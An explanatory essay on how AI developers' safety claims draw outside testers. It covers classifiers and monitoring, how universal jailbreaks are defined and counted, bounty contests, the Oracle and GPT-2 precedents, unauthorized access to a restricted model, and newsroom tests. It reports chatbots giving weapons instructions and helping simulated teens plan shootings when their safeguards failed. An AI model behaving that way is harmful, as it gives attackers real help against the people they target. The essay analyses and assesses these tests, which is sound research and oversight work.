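# How public safety claims by AI developers shape who tests their models and how

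## What developers claim about safety, and who tests the claims

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, make public claims about how safe their models are, how well they are safeguarded, and how dangerous they could be if misused. People outside those companies then test the models for news stories, research papers or prize money, or because a government employs them to. The claims and the tests affect each other. A company that announces that nobody has managed to break its model gives outsiders a target, and its wording suggests what would count as a break. Developers write much of the public record on safeguards themselves, so outside tests are one of the few checks on it.

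### How developers guard a chat model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Chat models learn from huge amounts of internet text, and without safeguards, users can coax them into explaining, for instance, how to buy illegal firearms online. That example comes from The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The usual first remedy is refusal training, which works only partly. The developer shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer, hoping it will learn to recognise similar ones.

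Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, use classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they classify as harmful. For the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic listed which content it allowed and which it forbade. Recipes for mustard were allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas were not. Anthropic then had Claude generate a large number of sample requests and answers from that list, and trained the classifiers on them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer.

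Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block a lot of cybersecurity work that was probably harmless so that it would be more certain to catch the harmful work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of over-blocked requests a "safety margin". The margin complicates outside testing because a tester who gets a forbidden request past the classifier may not have reached anything dangerous.

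The last layer, monitoring, works mostly after the fact. Developers look through traffic for patterns of misuse and can restrict or ban the accounts behind them. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Anthropic announced in its launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Through monitoring, Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in attempted attacks on roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but only after the attacks had begun.

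Engineers call this stacking of independent layers defence-in-depth. If one layer fails, others remain. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, lists developers' adoption of this approach among its highlights.

The meaning of a test result depends on which layers of safeguards were active. OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in its system card on the model without classifiers, while a member of the public with an ordinary account faces all the layers. An outsider who extracts one bad answer has got past the refusal training and the classifiers on that occasion, but not necessarily the review that could close the account the next day. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, points out, however, that when anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make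 up the model), users can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off the other safeguards.

### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the aim as making the system produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. Red-teaming is the broader practice of looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail, and developers use both their own staff and outsiders to do it.

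A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak tends to get stuck at the next step.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 defined it as anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The AI Security Institute looks for a method that works across a range of malicious requests, and reports that the methods it has found give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In Anthropic's bounty on an early version of its classifiers, a method counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

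In December 2025 the institute reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the work required had changed. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak one leading model, while another model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the testers often found other areas much easier. In its launch post, Anthropic calls complete prevention of universal jailbreaks "likely impossible", and OpenAI expects some to exist for any model of the present type. It is therefore more useful to ask how much effort it takes to jailbreak a guarded model and what the attacker gains by doing so.

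Uplift is how much a model's answer adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft proposal for a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Under it, a jailbreak that provides no uplift goes in the lowest band, however many tasks it unlocks. The company acknowledged at the time that the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks.

### Six kinds of safety claim

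Safety claims come in six kinds, and they differ mostly in what it would take to prove them wrong.

An absolute claim calls a model safe without qualification, so one bad answer is enough to refute it. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 at the top of its launch post as a model that "we've made safe for general use"; the admission about universal jailbreaks comes much further down. Absolute claims also appear where there is no room for qualifications. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told Clare Duffy of CNN that "I want to make an AI that you trust your kids to use", which is more an aim than a finding but sounds like a promise. Advertisements go further. The Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold Kumma, a talking teddy bear, as a kid-safe companion, according to *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

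Comparative claims are much harder to refute. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model", which could be true of weak safeguards if the earlier ones were weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors" against jailbreaks. It also reported, against the company's interest, that misbehaviour is harder to catch by reading Astra's written reasoning than by reading that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

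A measured rate holds only for the attacks tested, although it looks like the most scientific kind of safety claim. A human attacker can try something else. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, or, in a more quotable form, that the guarded model refused over 95% of them. The attempts were 10,000 machine-written prompts, so about 440 still worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives Astra a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. According to the system card, published two days later, other AI models had written the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the improvement more believable.

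Some developers support their safety claims by reporting how much effort went into searching for flaws. Part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for nearly 23 years. Anthropic reported human hours instead, with over 3,000 in its first classifier bounty. These numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI's red-teamers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't, so an hour of their searching should find more. They also found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. A large total of hours means little unless the developer also reports what the search found.

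In a none-found claim, a developer reports that testers looked for a flaw and found none. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. It wrote in its launch post that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but added that the AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief first test. OpenAI likewise reported that four private red-teaming organisations had found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria, which covered how much forbidden behaviour a method unlocked and how much of the model's skill survived. Such claims hold only until somebody succeeds, and until then ambitious testers know from them that they could still be the first.

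In a danger claim, a developer says that its model can do serious harm, often as a reason to restrict it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of organisations because the model was so quick at finding software vulnerabilities. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A danger claim is both a warning and good advertising, since only a very capable model could deserve it. Outsiders have trouble checking the claim when the developer withholds the dangerous version. The claim also makes a jailbreak more valuable. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards,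 so anyone who completely broke Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

Developers use unqualified adjectives about safety mostly in launch posts, interviews and advertisements. The conditions behind those adjectives are in the system card, which for Astra has more than 70 figures, and presumably few people outside the field read that far.

### Who tests, and what they get for it

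Journalists test products that their readers might use, and they get a better story when a chatbot doesn't behave as its maker promised. Consumer groups such as PIRG, the American organisation that tested the Kumma bear, work in much the same way and need the press to report their results.

Hobbyists, or jailbreakers, test models out of curiosity, for standing among their peers and sometimes for money. Anthropic thanked the winners of its 2025 public contest by name and paid them $55,000 in total. Others announce jailbreaks independently, like the hacker in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, whose result the company declined to recognise. Some keep what they find secret so that they can use the loophole before developers close it.

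Academics need publications, and a finding that holds for many systems makes a stronger paper than a finding about one. Researchers in Italy, for example, reported one technique that worked on 31 AI systems.

Security firms make money by red-teaming models for developers or by selling protection to businesses that use AI. For firms that sell protection, publishing a way around a model's safeguards is also marketing. One such firm, LayerX, told Anthropic about a loophole in Claude that was still open when the New York Times wrote about it weeks later. Some researchers work in both academia and the security industry. Matt Fredrikson, for example, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and also runs Gray Swan, a startup that has tested models with OpenAI.

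An AI developer's rivals are often also its partners. Amazon develops its own models, offers Claude through its cloud service, and employs the researchers whose report on Fable 5 preceded the US government's restrictions on the model in June 2026. Company researchers are paid whether or not they publish, but their employer has an interest in protecting its customers and comparing itself with a competitor.

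Government institutes, mainly the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models with public money. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and better public understanding as the official reasons for publishing. The institutes get access that other outsiders lack, partly on the developer's terms. For example, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, British testers found a universal jailbreak in the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while working through malicious queries that OpenAI had provided.

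### From claim to evidence

Tests of safety claims follow much the same steps whoever runs them. Someone makes a claim, a tester chooses a target, runs a test and publishes the result, the company responds, and some evidence remains that other people can use. The case of Kumma, a toy bear made by FoloToy, included all of these steps in late 2025. FoloToy had promised a kid-safe companion. PIRG chose the bear, held long conversations with it, and reported that it had said where to find knives and matches and had moved on to explicit sexual talk as its filters weakened. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), OpenAI, FoloToy's supplier, responded that it had suspended the toymaker for violating its policies. The evidence shows that the bear could behave this way, which refutes the "kid-safe" claim. Finding out how often an ordinary child would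 run into such a conversation would take a different test.

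## How a claim draws testers and decides what counts as a break

FoloToy's promise about its Kumma bear gave PIRG a reason to choose that bear for testing, and meant that one bad conversation was enough for a story. It is harder to show that safety claims steer testers in general. The only case with before-and-after numbers involves a database in 2001, and the company's own staff supplied the numbers.

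### A tester's expected return

Testers have limited time and many models to choose from, so choosing a target is a bet. Let p be the tester's chance of success, A the attention that a break earns, B any payment, and c the cost in time and money, with A, B and c in the same units. The expected return is then

p(A + B) − c

A strong safety claim raises A, because breaking a model that its developer called secure is news. It may also signal a lower p, since developers usually have some grounds for their confidence.

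In an invented example, two developers pay nothing for breaks (B = 0), and testing either one's model costs 2. The first developer has made modest claims. A tester has an even chance of breaking its model (p = 0.5) and would earn a little attention (A = 10), so the expected return is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The second developer has called its model the best guarded in the industry, with some justification. The tester is less likely to break it (p = 0.2) but would earn more attention (A = 30), so the expected return is 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4. The tester therefore chooses the better guarded model, despite an 80% chance of failing.

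When costs are equal and nobody pays, testers gain more from the harder target if attention grows by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks. Here attention triples while the chance falls by a factor of 2.5. If the second model were slightly harder, with p = 0.15, its return would drop to 2.5 and the tester would choose the first. Equal payments also favour the easier target, because testers collect on it more often. If both developers paid 10 for a break, the first model would return 8 and the second 6, so a developer running a contest on its best-guarded model may have to offer more.

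This crude model treats attention as a benefit, but an established company might lose more than it gains by publicly breaking a rival's product, which would make A negative. The model also leaves out curiosity, which leads hobbyists to jailbreak models on release day even when the developer has claimed very little.

### Matching the test to the claim

The wording of a claim also affects p, because it determines what a tester has to produce. Absolute claims are the easiest to break, since one bad answer is enough and a reporter might find it in an afternoon. A careless boast can therefore raise A without lowering p. In the example above, a model with p = 0.5 and A = 30 would be worth 13 to the tester.

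Testing a measured rate takes a sample. Anthropic's 2025 figure of 4.4% for its guarded model implies about 44 successful jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts, so a screenshot of one is consistent with the figure. Even 100 attempts are too few for a precise test, because a true rate of 4.4% would usually give between one and eight successes. Eighty successes in 1,000 would be very unlikely to happen by chance at that rate, but they would contradict Anthropic's figure only if the prompts resembled the machine-written ones used to measure it. Eighty successes with a new kind of attack would arguably be a more useful finding, but they wouldn't make the original measurement wrong.

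Testing a comparative claim requires running the same attacks on both models. The result depends heavily on the choice of attacks, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. The work is also dull, and finding that a model is slightly less robust than advertised would attract little attention, so presumably few outsiders do it.

To check a claim about how much effort went into testing, outsiders need a log showing the hours spent, who searched, what access they had, what they tried and what they found. Breaking a model in ten hours doesn't disprove a developer's statement that its testers spent 1,000 hours, because they may well have spent that time, perhaps looking in the wrong places. Outside testers need to keep a log too, because a screenshot of a break doesn't show whether it took ten minutes or a week.

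A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is the hardest kind to refute, because a single alarming answer doesn't count. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, even getting answers to nine of the ten forbidden questions would not have been enough. The developer usually defines what counts as universal, so it also decides which results fall short. Many testers probably end up with real results that don't refute the claim.

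When a developer says its model is too dangerous to release, a sceptic has to show that the model can do less than the developer claims, or that withholding it achieves little because others can build the same thing. Both are difficult to show without the model, so outsiders have to build a copy, persuade the developer to give them access, or get access without permission.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

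In November 2001 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the database company Oracle, launched an advertising campaign with the slogan "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." According to The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*, Ellison said seven weeks into the campaign that attempts on the company's website had increased tenfold. Mark Jarvis, Oracle's marketing chief, said attacks had risen from roughly 3,000 a week before the campaign to 30,000 after it began.

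Two years later Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, gave a slightly different account, saying that port scans of Oracle's network had jumped from 2,000 a week to 30,000 (Chapman, 2003, *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*). A port scan is an automated check for open entrances to a network, not a break-in. Davidson blamed the campaign for the increase: "We were really flinging down the gauntlet."

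These measurements are poor. Jarvis and Davidson either counted different things or described the same thing differently, and their starting figures differ by half. Both worked for Oracle, and Jarvis had a reason to favor a large number, since 30,000 failed attacks a week helped sell a product advertised as unbreakable. He also called the campaign the company's most successful marketing effort. Chapman attended the conference as Oracle's guest. None of these reports includes an independent count.

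Even if the tenfold rise is real, the word "unbreakable" may not have caused all of it. Oracle put the slogan on billboards, in magazines, in emails and on web banners, and bought the top advertisement on Google for the word, according to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked*. An equally expensive campaign with a blander slogan would also have drawn many hackers' attention to Oracle. Press coverage of the boast and the attacks then added to the publicity. Attacks on computers were also rising generally. Oracle said in one of its own advertisements that annual security incidents had increased tenfold since 1997, but that rise took about four years, whereas Oracle reported a tenfold rise in seven weeks. The campaign probably had some effect, but how much of it came from the claim and how much from the advertising budget is unknown.

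The attacks were apparently poor. Jarvis said that most of the attackers were looking for holes in Windows NT, while Oracle's site ran on Unix, which suggests that they had not studied their target. Some of the traffic may have come from scripts that would have tried any site. The incentive model predicts something like this. When c is close to zero, even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile, so raising A brings in many low-effort attempts.

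The successful testers were a different group. In December 2001 David Litchfield, a British security researcher, disclosed a buffer overflow (a common programming error) in Oracle's application server that could let hackers take control remotely. Two security firms followed with less serious flaws. By January Oracle was working on fixes for at least seven more, all of which Litchfield had found. His company planned to sell a security scanner for Oracle products, and he came across these flaws while building it in the autumn of 2001, around the time the campaign began. He told reporters that the slogan didn't bother him. The campaign may therefore have had little to do with his choice of target. One of the more serious flaws had been in Oracle's database since at least 1999.

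The slogan changed how people read his results. The Register noted that Oracle's flaws were no worse or more numerous than those in other major software. People would have treated them as routine bugs to patch at any other company, but they contradicted Oracle's advertising campaign, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accused the company of lying.

Davidson replied that "unbreakable" was never a literal claim about the products. She wrote that it referred to 14 independent security evaluations that the database had passed, and to the company's commitment to security. That would have been a good, checkable claim if Oracle had put it on the billboards. She also argued that the slogan raised standards because Oracle had to live up to it. Oracle did fix the flaws reasonably fast, as Litchfield agreed, but it presumably would have done so without the slogan.

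Oracle kept calling its database unbreakable after the analyst firm Giga Information Group published a report on three of its flaws, according to CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?*. Giga analyst Mike Rasmussen warned other companies against public security challenges because a fair number embarrass the vendor.

### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

A claim that a model is dangerous appeals to testers in a different way from Oracle's claim that they couldn't get in. OpenAI made an early danger claim in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it could be misused, for example to produce fake news or automate abuse on social media. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI released a much smaller version immediately and larger ones in May and August.

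By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. This alone doesn't show that the danger claim attracted anyone, because GPT-2 was among the best language models of its time and researchers routinely copy impressive results. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the fast.ai website, already assumed that others would replicate the model. It estimated that the first copy would take at least a couple of months, and that about $20,000 of hardware could train the model in ten months.

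The best evidence on motive comes from interviews with the people who made the copies. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed Connor Leahy, who as an undergraduate in Munich announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 model and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. Leahy said that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", something magical and scary, and that this made copying it cooler. He also assumed that the company was hoarding information out of greed. His account is very direct evidence that a danger claim raised A, although it is one person's recollection.

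Cost also mattered. Google gave Leahy free use of its computers, worth around $43,000 by his estimate. He put his own contribution at about 200 hours and €600–800 in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he wrote as ConnorJL. He told Shevlane that he had basically given up when Google offered him more powerful machines, so the mystique alone would probably not have been enough. Google had commercial reasons for the offer, since every GPT-2 copy trained on its chips helped advertise them.

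Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported that it scored 43.79 on one test against 18.67 for OpenAI's model, and 109.47 against 8.63 on another. Lower is better on both. He suspected that his model wrote worse text than the smallest version OpenAI had already made public. By then he had decided against releasing his own. A call with OpenAI's head of policy had left him unconvinced, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later persuaded him that the AI community needed a norm of letting people be cautious.

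On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put their copy online. On most tests it scored slightly below OpenAI's largest model and above its second largest. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language models had just copied it for about $50,000 of computing. They were challenging the policy of withholding the model. They didn't test whether GPT-2 was dangerous, and copying it successfully isn't evidence either way.

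OpenAI's announcement seems to have had the opposite effect on established companies. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this was to avoid bad press. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the risk was overstated but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues. Hugging Face, an AI startup, also held back, partly because it thought going first would be unfair to OpenAI. Leahy had guessed that the mystique would put off well-established people while attracting someone like him. In the terms of the model, A was positive for a student and negative for a company with a reputation to protect. Salesforce was an exception, releasing a slightly larger model in September with a long discussion of the ethics of doing so.

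The announcement also interested people with worse intentions, at least briefly. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. The paper attributes these discussions to media attention after the launch. They had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. State-backed groups don't plan in public, so the monitoring would have missed them.

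OpenAI left direct tests of the danger to a few researchers it had approved. It gave four institutions access to the larger models under agreed conditions. One of them, Cornell University, found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Most AI researchers had to wait for the public releases, and some complained that journalists had got to try GPT-2 first.

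OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 after finding minimal evidence of misuse. An employee told Shevlane that the existence of similar models had contributed to the decision.

The restricted access may have mattered more than the safety warning. Leahy and some friends later set out to copy GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which OpenAI offered commercially through a private test programme without releasing the model itself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he says that the project began as a bit of fun and that researchers needed a model they could open up and study, but this time he doesn't mention the thrill of doing something forbidden.

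### The group that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped them get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

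The group reached Mythos within hours of the danger claim, but its reported motives don't suggest that the claim drew it there. Its members belong to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased AI models. According to Gizmodo, Bloomberg's source said they wanted to play around with new models, not wreak havoc. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) reports that they had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that they used Mythos to build simple websites, which would be an odd choice if its ability to break into computers had attracted them.

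This account comes from one anonymous person connected to the group, who had good reason to make it sound harmless. The source supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration, but those prove access, not motive. The timing is also ambiguous. The group got in on the first day, which suggests it was already looking before the announcement. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Fortune had already reported the model's existence after an earlier security lapse, so the group's members could have heard about it beforehand. They were probably looking for unreleased models of any kind, and Mythos was the most famous one available. The claim that it was dangerous may have made getting access more impressive.

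Access may also have been easier to get than the fuss suggested. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought this meant thousands of people could use it and that a leak was bound to happen.

Commentators nevertheless used the episode to judge the danger claim. Daring Fireball argued that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, making the leak a colossal failure, or the leak was no big deal and Anthropic had exaggerated. The first half is reasonable, but nothing the group did supports the second, because its members reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and so learned nothing about the abilities in question. They had shown that Anthropic's restriction could be bypassed. Meanwhile, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, which might have had more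 use for the model, reportedly had no access.

A developer called Kye Gomez has also tried to replicate Mythos, publishing OpenMythos, a guess in code at how the model is built. Winsome Marketing's *Someone Is Trying to Reverse-Engineer Anthropic's AI* reports that the project collected over 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Gomez describes the project as structured speculation, and adding a star takes one click, so the stars show at most how many people would like to see inside a model they can't access.

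## Journalists: tests built around a company's promise

Newsrooms run some of the quickest and cheapest tests of safety claims. A reporter quotes a company's promise, poses as an ordinary user, keeps asking until the chatbot gives an answer that will alarm readers, and then asks the company for comment. The company often replies with another promise, which another reporter can quote.

Three tests from 2025 and 2026 followed this pattern on very different scales. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how reporters tried a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published a test in which their researchers posed as violent teenagers on ten chatbots. Two months later, Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported a 20-minute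 conversation in which ChatGPT helped one of its journalists with a simulated mass shooting.

A company's safety claim matters most when the reporter writes the story, because readers learn from it what the chatbot should have done and see a bad answer as a broken promise. The claim seems to have mattered less in the choice of what to test. The Mother Jones reporter had investigated mass shootings for 14 years and was following up evidence that attackers had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's talk of improved safeguards was an extra reason to try it. CNN and CCDH picked chatbots popular with teenagers. NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company publicly asked for vulnerability reports in August 2025, so that invitation may have mattered as much as any safety claim.

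### The promises that reporters quoted

NBC News quoted two claims by OpenAI. The company had said that o4-mini, one of the models that failed, passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. It had also introduced two downloadable models with the words "Safety is foundational to our approach to releasing all our models". A jailbreak refutes neither claim, because the first is about effort and the second is too vague for any test to refute. The reporters themselves noted that developers don't promise immunity to jailbreaks.

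Other outlets were less precise about this. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) described a worrying gap between OpenAI's "stated safety goals" and how well its models resist misuse. That criticism is fair, but missing a goal is different from making a false statement.

OpenAI had said that it consulted hundreds of mental health clinicians and improved ChatGPT's safeguards, partly to steer troubled users towards help. A Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT in April 2026 and found the conversation hard to reconcile with this claim. But a single conversation can't show whether ChatGPT would have done worse a year earlier.

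CNN's target was broader, and *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* (Hart, 2026) compares the results with AI companies' repeated promises to protect younger users. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that CNN also accused companies of overstating their safety records. For example, OpenAI had reported blocking 100% of violent content, but CNN found that ChatGPT refused in only 37.5% of cases, according to The Daily Perspective's *Chatbots Fail Teens Planning Violence, Study Finds* (2026). An AI system wrote that summary, so it may not reproduce OpenAI's claim exactly.

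If the summary is right, this is the only claim in the three stories specific enough to check, but the two figures probably measure different things. Developers' tests tend to use openly harmful requests. Many of CNN's final questions would have been innocent coming from somebody else, so the chatbot had to connect them with what the user had said a minute earlier. ChatGPT could have blocked everything in OpenAI's test and still failed CNN's. In that case OpenAI's number was accurate, but parents could learn very little from it about the conversations they were worried about.

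### What the reporters did and found

NBC News used the same jailbreak on every model. It worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time, though the article doesn't give the number of attempts for either. OpenAI's two downloadable models, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%). GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT, refused in all 20 attempts. Twenty attempts can't rule out that the jailbreak works on GPT-5 one time in ten, but if GPT-5 were as vulnerable as GPT-5-mini, it would almost certainly have failed at least once.

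The 97.2% is the most dramatic of these figures but probably the least informative, because users can strip the refusal training from a downloaded model anyway, so a jailbreak adds little. The 49% matters more because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5-mini once they hit a usage limit, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions the switch in its introduction, but most users presumably never read it and didn't know that the new model had much weaker defences against this jailbreak.

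The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All four declined to answer. This doesn't show that OpenAI's rivals were safer in general, because the reporters had found a method that happened to work on OpenAI's models, and a different one might have worked on Grok.

CNN and CCDH spread their effort more evenly. The researchers say they posed as Daniel in the United States and Liam in Europe, according to a passage of CNN's article quoted on a discussion forum by highplainsdem (2026) in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*. They put four questions to each chatbot. The first two suggested a troubled user with an interest in violence, and the last two asked for practical help. Hart counts 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine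 in Ireland, covering school attacks, assassinations and bombings. The researchers ran everything twice, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That makes 72 answers to requests for practical help per chatbot, and 720 in all.

The blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* reproduces the key findings of CCDH's report. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% and Claude in 68%. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, in 76% of its answers. Character.AI, a service where people chat with role-playing characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

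Samples of this size are big enough to separate Claude from Perplexity, but not to support a finer ranking. My AI's 54% corresponds to 39 refusals in 72 answers. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 50% would score at least that high by chance more than a quarter of the time, so "eight in ten" could easily have been nine. Answers within one conversation also tend to resemble each other, so 72 of them carry less information than 72 separate conversations would. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still eyebrow-raising. It also described My AI as a mere wrapper around ChatGPT, but ChatGPT refused less often. The difference may be due to Snapchat's own settings or to chance.

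Mother Jones tested ChatGPT in only two conversations. Its reporter opened a free account on 14 April 2026 and got some firearms training advice before the safeguards took effect. On a second account, ChatGPT went much further and gave tactical advice with a lot of encouragement, although the reporter never said outright that the plan was to kill people. The safeguards returned towards the end, lapsed once more and then held. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the two conversations went so differently, and two are too few to show whether ChatGPT fails like this in half of such conversations or in one out of fifty.

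Starting again on a new account does at least resemble what attackers do. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and that this person then opened another account.

The reporter also asked ChatGPT whether its guardrails were adequate and printed the reply, which began "Yes, absolutely." A chatbot has no special knowledge of how well its own safeguards work, so the reply is not evidence that they are adequate.

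### What the tests are worth as evidence

| | NBC News | CNN and CCDH | Mother Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, plus a brief check of four rivals | Ten | OpenAI |
| Sample | 250 attempts on the downloadable models, 20 on GPT-5, no number given for the other two | 72 answers per chatbot | Two conversations, one of which went far |
| Who judged the answers | An outside researcher read ten of them | The investigators | An anonymous outside expert read everything |
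| Prompts | Withheld | Partly published | Largely published |
| Time from test to publication | Not stated | Three to four months | About three weeks |

CNN and CCDH had the best sampling. Only they put the same questions to every product and counted refusals as carefully as failures. NBC News has good numbers for some models but tested the rest only lightly. The Mother Jones conversation shows that ChatGPT could give such answers, but not how often it does.

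To judge whether the answers were dangerous, NBC News gave ten of them to Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University. Batalis found that many of the steps looked right on their own, but that the model seemed to have combined them from several sources, so anyone who followed the whole recipe would probably fail. This is the most useful expert opinion in the three stories because it addresses uplift, whereas a refusal rate only measures how often the model declined to answer. It also makes the headline less frightening. But all ten answers came from oss-120b, so they are little evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT user could have got from GPT-5-mini.

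Measuring uplift properly requires a comparison group, and newsrooms seldom have the time or money for one. The same article describes a study that Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025. Groups of eight to ten people without relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a bioweapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and others with only the internet. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the people with Claude had an advantage.

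The expert Mother Jones consulted had decades of experience with real threat cases and compared the transcript with confidential material from some of them. He called the results "very disturbing". He thought it dangerous that potential attackers could get practical guidance and support together without any real questioning, and stressed that young mass shooters are often ambivalent beforehand. Counting refusals would detect the guidance but not the support. The expert spoke anonymously, so readers can't check his expertise.

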